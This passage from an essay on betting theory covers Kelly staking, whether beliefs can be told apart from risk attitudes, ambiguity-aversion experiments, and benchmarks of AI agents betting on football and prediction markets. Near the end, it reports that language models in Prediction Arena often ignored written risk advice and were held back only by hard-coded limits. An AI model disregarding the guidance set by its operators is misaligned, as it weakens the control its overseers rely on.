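The shopkeeper described earlier will lose 300 dollars if a certain candidate wins. Suppose this would leave her with 700 dollars instead of 1,000, and she puts the probability of a win at 0.55. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/700 to her if the candidate wins and 1/1,000 if not. Her risk-neutral probability is therefore 0.636, and she will buy her first contract at any price below that. At 0.60 she buys 129 contracts, although she expects to lose 5 cents on each, because they insure her against the candidate winning.

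Asking her about more prices wouldn't reveal this. If she maximizes expected log wealth, she buys

(550 − 865r)/(r(1 − r))

contracts at price r. A Kelly bettor with 865 dollars, no shop and a probability of 0.636 buys exactly the same number at every price. To tell them apart, the observer has to know about the shop.

Nau adds that when experts bet with one another until their prices agree, an observer can't tell how much of the agreement comes from learning from each other and how much comes from the bets changing what money is worth to them in each outcome. He doesn't consider this a disaster for decision analysis. The value of an investment depends on both the probability of each outcome and the worth of a dollar in it, so an analyst can often use the product of the two without separating them. But a public health official who wants to know the chance of an epidemic needs the probability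 alone.

Racetrack odds raise a similar problem. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) describe two families of theories of why bets on long shots lose so much money. One uses the prices bettors pay to work out how much they like risk, and the other holds that they misjudge the probabilities. In both cases, researchers must assume something about either bettors' beliefs or their taste for risk before they can infer the other from the odds.

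### Different bettors, identical bets

The table shows six bettors, each of whom buys 100 contracts at a price of 0.40. Negative numbers are sales.

| Bettor | Best estimate | Contracts at 0.30 | At 0.40 | At 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget: full Kelly with $240 | 0.50 | 229 | 100 | 0 |
| Risk-averse: half Kelly with $480 | 0.50 | 229 | 100 | 0 |
| Deferential: full Kelly with $1,000, but gives the price a weight of 76 percent | 0.50 | 229 | 100 | 0 |
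| Graded belief: indifferent to risk, penalizes implausible probabilities | 0.50 | 229 | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed range: worst-case Kelly with $1,000 and a range of 0.424 to 0.576 | 0.50 | 590 | 100 | 0 |
| Hedger: full Kelly with $1,000, or $900 if the event happens | 0.40 | 562 | 100 | −280 |

The first four bettors make the same bets at every price, not only at these three. The one with graded belief uses the logarithmic penalty that earlier produced the Kelly rule, with a constant of 240 dollars. Of the four, only she has an imprecise belief, but an observer could not tell this from how much she stakes at each price.

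The bettor with a fixed range differs from these four because she doesn't trade at prices between 0.424 and 0.576. This no-bet zone alone doesn't show that her belief is imprecise, because Morris's precise buyer also has one and a bookmaker with no doubt sets two prices. The hedger thinks 0.40 is exactly the right price. Her 100 contracts cancel the 100 dollars she stands to lose, and an observer who doesn't know about that loss would mistake her for a Kelly bettor with 940 dollars and an estimate of 0.426.

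This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right. An experimenter therefore has to change something besides the price.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

The next table gives the number of contracts each bettor would buy at 0.40 after one change in her circumstances.

| Bettor | Extra $240, whatever happens | Price drawn at random | More evidence, same estimate |
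|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-averse | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Deferential | 124 | 417 | more than 100 |
| Graded belief | 100 | 100 | more than 100 |
| Fixed range | 124 | 100 | more than 100 |
| Hedger | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Giving the first four bettors extra money tells them apart only under strong assumptions. The bettor with graded belief might tolerate doubt better once she is richer, in which case her bet would grow too. A bettor who keeps her betting money separate from her savings may ignore the gift, and the experimenter would then have to increase her betting budget itself. The experimenter can identify the hedger by insuring her against her 100-dollar loss, because she then won't bet at 0.40.

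Drawing the price at random removes any information it might contain, so the deferential bettor has no reason to move her estimate towards it and buys 417 contracts. The opponent must also be unable to pick only the bets that suit him, for example if a computer has to accept whatever she chooses. But people may not believe they are safe from exploitation. Morris points out that nobody could exploit the subjects in Ellsberg's two-urn problem, since they were free to choose either colour, yet many still avoided the unknown urn. Like Al-Najjar and Weinstein, he traces this to a habit from ordinary life, which may persist even when an experiment removes the informed opponent.

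Another test is to give bettors more evidence without changing their best estimate, such as 50 successes in 100 trials instead of 5 in 10. For a single bet, bettors with a small budget or a dislike of risk need only the mean of their belief, so they don't change their bets. Those with imprecise beliefs bet more, but so does the deferential bettor, because her own estimate now deserves more weight. This test therefore has to be combined with the random price to tell the two apart. If the opponent knows about the new evidence, a precise bettor may bet less, by Morris's argument, but if she receives it secretly, the opponent has no new reason for caution.

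The experimenter can also pay in lottery tickets instead of dollars, with each ticket adding the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize. A bettor who cares only about that chance values her last ticket as much as her first, so dislike of risk and a small budget no longer give her a reason to hold back. If her estimate is 0.50 and the price is 0.40, she stakes all her tickets. The deferential bettor and the one with a fixed range do the same, since both value the contract at 0.424. Only the bettor with graded belief may still stake just some of her tickets. This method doesn't remove the hedger's motive, because she is 100 dollars poorer if the event happens and the prize is then worth more to her.

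When hidden information could explain each of a bettor's choices on its own, Morris proposes checking whether the explanations are consistent with each other. A bettor might avoid betting on red because she suspects the organiser put few red balls in the urn, and avoid betting on black because she suspects he put in few black ones. If he filled the urn before either bet and can't choose which one she takes, the two suspicions can't both be right. If she has to assume something different about him each time to justify her choices, Morris would count that as compelling evidence that she is averse to uncertainty itself.

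## How people and AI agents size bets in experiments

People who are told the probability of an event don't have to estimate it, so doubt about their own estimate can't make them bet less. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) told 61 people that a simulated coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and gave each of them 25 dollars and half an hour to bet on it at even odds. Most of the players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Players could stake any part of their money on either side of each flip, and they kept what they had at the end, up to a limit of 250 dollars. They learned about the limit only when a winning bet would take them to it.

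### A coin with a known bias

A contract on heads costs 50 cents in this game and is worth 60. Under the Kelly rule, a player stakes 20 percent of their money on every flip, or 5 dollars on the first flip and then 6 after a win or 4 after a loss. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always stakes the same share, anywhere from 10 to 20 percent, reaches the limit 95 percent of the time. Only 21 percent of the actual players reached it, even counting everyone who finished with at least 200 dollars. A third of the players finished with less than they started with, including the 28 percent who went bust.

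The average stake was 15 percent of a player's money. Staking that share steadily would have been a good choice, since it is three quarters of the Kelly amount and keeps 94 percent of the growth. But the players' stakes varied widely. A player who alternates between staking nothing and staking 30 percent also averages 15 percent, yet her money grows only about 40 percent as fast as it would with a steady 15 percent. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Quite a few thought they should raise their stakes after losing, while others made small bets of a constant size. Players bet about as badly late in the game as early on. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of them finished well below the average payout of 91 dollars. One barely doubled the initial 25 dollars and the other broke even.

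Two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, and almost half did so more than five times, although a contract on tails was worth 10 cents less than it cost. Some may have doubted what they had been told about the coin, but three quarters of those who were later asked and answered said they had believed it. The 13 players who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, as if they expected the run to end.

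Slow play probably explains part of the gap between the players and the simulations. Players had time for about 300 flips but averaged 119, partly because some went bust or reached the limit early. A player who bets 15 percent of her money on every flip reaches the limit within 119 flips only about 60 percent of the time. But she goes bust about 1 percent of the time, so slow play can't explain why 28 percent of the players went bust.

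Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the Kelly rule may not be ideal here. Most people dislike risk more than a Kelly bettor does, but most also have savings besides the 25 dollars, which is a reason to bet more boldly. Savings would justify staking everything on the last flip. Earlier in the game, though, going bust also means losing all later chances to bet, and winnings above the limit are worthless. Even a player who cares only about her expected payout should therefore try to reach the limit as reliably as possible. Betting a steady 10 to 20 percent of her money on each flip does this well, while betting a steady 5 or 40 percent reaches the limit only about 70 percent of the time.

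The edge on heads was always 10 cents, so the experiment tested whether people adjust their stakes to their wealth, but not whether they adjust them to the edge. Testing whether they adjust to the edge requires prices that change.

### Three contracts at changing prices

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014), 154 people divided a budget among three contracts in each of 50 rounds. Exactly one contract would pay. The second had a known probability of 1/3, and the first and third shared the remaining 2/3 in a proportion the participants weren't told, so the experiment resembles Ellsberg's three-colour urn with prices added. A computer drew new prices for every round and chose one round at random to pay out.

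The table shows how different people would spend 60 dollars if the contracts cost 20, 30 and 50 cents. Setting aside any aversion to ambiguity, all of them think the first and third contracts are equally likely to pay.

| Bettor | First contract (unknown), $0.20 | Second contract (known), $0.30 | Third contract (unknown), $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected profit | 300 | 0 | 0 |
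| Kelly | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| Kelly with α = 0.6 | 80 | 67 | 48 |
| Kelly with α = 0.75 | 57 | 67 | 57 |
| Avoids all risk | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The Kelly bettor spends 20 dollars on each contract, whatever the prices. Holding 40 contracts of each kind is equivalent to holding 40 dollars in cash, so her actual bets are the remaining 60 contracts on the first event and 27 on the second. The next two bettors follow the α-maxmin rule, where α is the weight on the worst case, and allow for any split of the unknown 2/3 probability between the first and third events. They hold more equal numbers of the first and third contracts so that their payoff depends less on that split. With α = 0.75, a bettor holds exactly equal numbers unless one of the two contracts costs more than three times as much as the other, because of the same kind of kink that produces a no-bet zone.

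Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Ever since Ellsberg* and found people who behaved much like several of these bettors. One spent almost the same amount on each contract in every round, as a Kelly bettor would. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest contract, and a third bought nearly equal numbers of all three regardless of price. A fourth bought nearly equal numbers of the two unknown contracts but a different number of the known one, which suggests aversion to ambiguity. Some people therefore adjust their bets to prices much as the Kelly rule prescribes, while others adjust them far more or hardly at all.

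### How well each theory fits

In the original analysis, Ahn and colleagues could not reject expected utility for a majority of participants. Most of the others showed statistically significant ambiguity aversion, ambiguity seeking, pessimism or optimism. These estimates assumed a particular formula for utility. Dembo and colleagues instead tested whether any increasing utility function could fit each person's choices.

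Each person got a score between 0 and 1 for each theory. A score of 0.90 means the person's choices fit the theory once every budget is reduced by 10 percent, so the person gave up at most a tenth of the budget through choices the theory cannot explain. The table gives the percentage of people above each of three scores.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
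| Kinked ambiguity model | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Single probability for each event | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Better of the last two for each person | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Upper limit for models with several probabilities | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

The kinked model is the α-maxmin rule with α chosen to fit each person best. Under the single-probability model, a person treats the three contracts as equally likely to pay but need not maximize expected utility. For example, she may give extra weight to bad outcomes whether or not she knows their probabilities. Neither model describes everyone well. The kinked model fitted better for 42.9 percent of people, the single-probability model fitted better for 44.8 percent, and the two tied for the rest.

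None of the 154 people made choices that fitted expected utility perfectly, but only 20 made choices consistent with any stable preferences. In a parallel experiment, 168 people faced the same task knowing that all three probabilities were 1/3, and their choices fitted expected utility about as poorly, so ambiguity was not the main reason for the poor fit.

A model that allows several probabilities is more flexible, so it would fit better even if people merely made random errors. To check this, Dembo and colleagues simulated people whose random choices fitted the single-probability model as well as the real participants' choices did. Allowing several probabilities improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which is good evidence that some of the real participants were averse to ambiguity.

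Participants' aversion to ambiguity was mild on average. An α of 0.5 means no aversion. The best-fitting value was usually just above 0.5 and almost always below 0.65. A person with α = 0.55 acts like a maxmin agent who thinks each unknown contract has between a 0.30 and 0.37 probability of paying out, although her information allows anything from 0 to 2/3. She holds equal numbers of the two unknown contracts only if one costs at most 22 percent more than the other. When several values of α fitted a person equally well, Dembo and colleagues took the one closest to 0.5, so their figures may slightly understate the aversion.

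Paying for one random round may also have hidden some aversion to ambiguity, because a person can use the random draw as a hedge. In an Ellsberg-type experiment that Dembo and colleagues cite, this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion. They think the effect is much smaller here, since people who don't know what prices are coming can hardly coordinate 50 separate choices. They did not test the smooth model, but it can't fit better than the upper limit in the last row.

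### Larger stakes

Hill's theory predicts that people rely on a wider range of probabilities when more is at stake. An experiment at Addis Ababa University, published in 2017, tested whether attitudes to ambiguity depend on the stakes. Students chose between sure amounts of money and bets on urns of eight numbered balls. One urn held each number once, while in the other some numbers could be missing and others repeated. The top prize was 120 birr for 83 students and 240 birr for another 62. The smaller prize was roughly a fifth to a quarter of a typical participant's monthly spending.

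With the larger prize, students were more averse to ambiguity when they were likely to win. When they were unlikely to win, they seemed somewhat more attracted to it, but the evidence was weaker. The two changes cancelled out on average. For losses, larger stakes instead increased aversion when a loss was unlikely and attraction when it was likely. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, had already found the same four attitudes in bets on stock indices. Doubling the stakes made them more extreme.

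The maxmin version of Hill's rule can't explain this, because a wider range of probabilities can only make an ambiguous bet less attractive to a maxmin agent. The results fit better if the range widens with the stakes but the agent also gives some weight to the best case. Suppose α is 0.6 and doubling the prize widens the range for an unlikely win from 0.05–0.25 to 0–0.40. The agent then values the bet as if her chance of winning had risen from 13 to 16 percent. If the range for a likely win widens from 0.75–0.95 to 0.60–1, her effective chance falls from 83 to 76 percent. Other explanations also fit the students' choices, such as larger stakes making people less sensitive to differences between middling probabilities when those probabilities are vague.

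In a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido, cited in Ozbek's *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026), people's aversion to ambiguity tended to fall as they became better off overall. Ozbek proposes a model in which the weight an agent gives to an event can depend on how well off she is. A guaranteed gain could then change how she bets, even if her utility is linear in money. Becoming richer is different from playing for a larger prize, so the same person could grow more careful as a bet gets larger and more relaxed as her savings grow.

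### Betting and disbelief

If ambiguity aversion comes from caution about acting, it should be weaker when people only report what they believe. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, asked people to rank how strongly they disbelieved various claims. A rank of 0 means no disbelief, higher whole numbers mean more, and infinity means the person thinks the claim is impossible. In a version of Ellsberg's urn problem, the paradoxical pattern in people's bets was much weaker in their ranks.

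This supports Hill's separation of belief from caution, but the ranking scale may be partly responsible. Someone who finds both colours entirely believable can give each a 0, even if she is slightly more inclined to bet on one of them. Another of Go and Anderson's experiments suggests that equal ranks come easily. After participants played hide-and-seek against a computer that chose among three rooms with equal probability, 56 percent ranked the rooms equally, but only 31 percent stated probabilities close to 1/3 for every room. Across all the patterns the computer used, however, stated probabilities correlated more strongly with the true ones (0.87) than ranks did (0.77). Ranks were better for expressing that people had no reason to favour one room, but not clearly better for expressing how likely each room was.

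### AI agents as bettors

An AI agent can know the Kelly formula and still fail to use it. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents received decades of match results, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds. They could write and run their own forecasting programs, and they got new data after each matchday. Their goal, as under the Kelly rule, was to maximize the long-run growth of their money. They had to bet at least once per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. Each model played the season five times, starting with the equivalent of 100,000 pounds.

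| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Excess log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. The last column shows how much worse the agents' probabilities were than the bookmakers' on the bets they placed, measured by the logarithmic score. All five models were less accurate than the odds, so they had no edge on average. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3 percent. Better bet sizing could have reduced the models' losses but not made them profitable on average.

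Poor sizing made many of the losses worse. In nine runs, the agent bet without using the Kelly rule or any other principled method, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it to bet. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly amount, then repeatedly formatted its commands incorrectly. It ended by accidentally staking 98 percent of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

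Agents also bet on edges they had reason to doubt. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained none of its Premier League matches. In one run, GLM-5 identified its apparent edge on Luton as an error and stopped betting on the club, but it kept betting on two other newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly judged an edge implausible but bet on it anyway because its forecasting program recommended the bet.

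In some runs, the agent became more cautious. In one, Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25 to 15 percent of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Runs that kept updating both their forecasts and their strategy lost 11 percent on average, compared with 70 percent for those that never did, although the stronger models were also the ones that adapted. These figures come from a single season and models available in early 2026, so newer models may do better.

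In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Raven-Agent to trade on the prediction market Polymarket. It too stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount by default. To see how much the betting rule mattered, the researchers replayed the agent's past forecasts at the original prices using several rules. Staking 10 dollars on each of 58 contracts lost 10.7 percent, and dividing the same total in proportion to the perceived edge lost 55.5 percent. They then removed trades that failed checks such as whether the forecaster was confident and the market data recent. On the remaining 42 contracts, flat stakes lost 4.7 percent, while a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 15.9 percent.

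Staking more on larger edges was so costly at first because the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329 over all the contracts whose results were known, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 0.50. A large perceived edge was therefore often just a large error. The replay suggests that a bettor should check whether her edges are real before staking more on the larger ones. It isn't evidence against betting in proportion to the edge, since quarter-Kelly stakes also grow with the edge. There were so few contracts, some of them still unresolved and valued at market prices, that a handful of results could change the ranking of the rules.

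Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six language models traded real money on Kalshi for 57 days. Each started with 10,000 dollars, and all six lost between 16 and 31 percent. The models often didn't follow written advice about risk, but they couldn't exceed limits built into the software, such as a cap of 15 percent of their money on any one market.

Language models can be averse to ambiguity too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B a bet with a 50 percent chance of winning and a similar bet with unknown odds. The model substantially preferred the known odds, even though it came close to maximizing expected value when it knew all the probabilities.

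### From actual bets to better ones

How people bet can reveal mistakes if they agree on the goal, though it doesn't show how they ought to bet. The coin players wanted to take home more money, and most could have expected to do so by making steady, moderate bets on heads. After discussing the Kelly rule with the players, Haghani and Dewey had the impression that the players would do better next time, but they didn't test this. If they were right, the players' erratic stakes were mistakes by the players' own standards.

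Ambiguity aversion is harder to judge, because many of Ellsberg's subjects stood by their choices on reflection. That makes a simple slip unlikely, but people can also stand by bad reasoning. The kinked model fits 43 percent of people better than the single-probability model, but this doesn't bear on the question. The case for a no-bet zone depends on how thin the evidence is, so it would be just as strong if everyone bet like Savage's ideal agent.

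Experiments matter when choosing a betting rule because the best rule for a perfect bettor may be a poor one for the people or AI agents that will use it. A Kelly bettor with accurate probabilities never needs a separate cap on her stakes, but a cap would have protected the 18 players who staked everything on one flip and the agent that accidentally bet almost all its money on Burnley and Luton.
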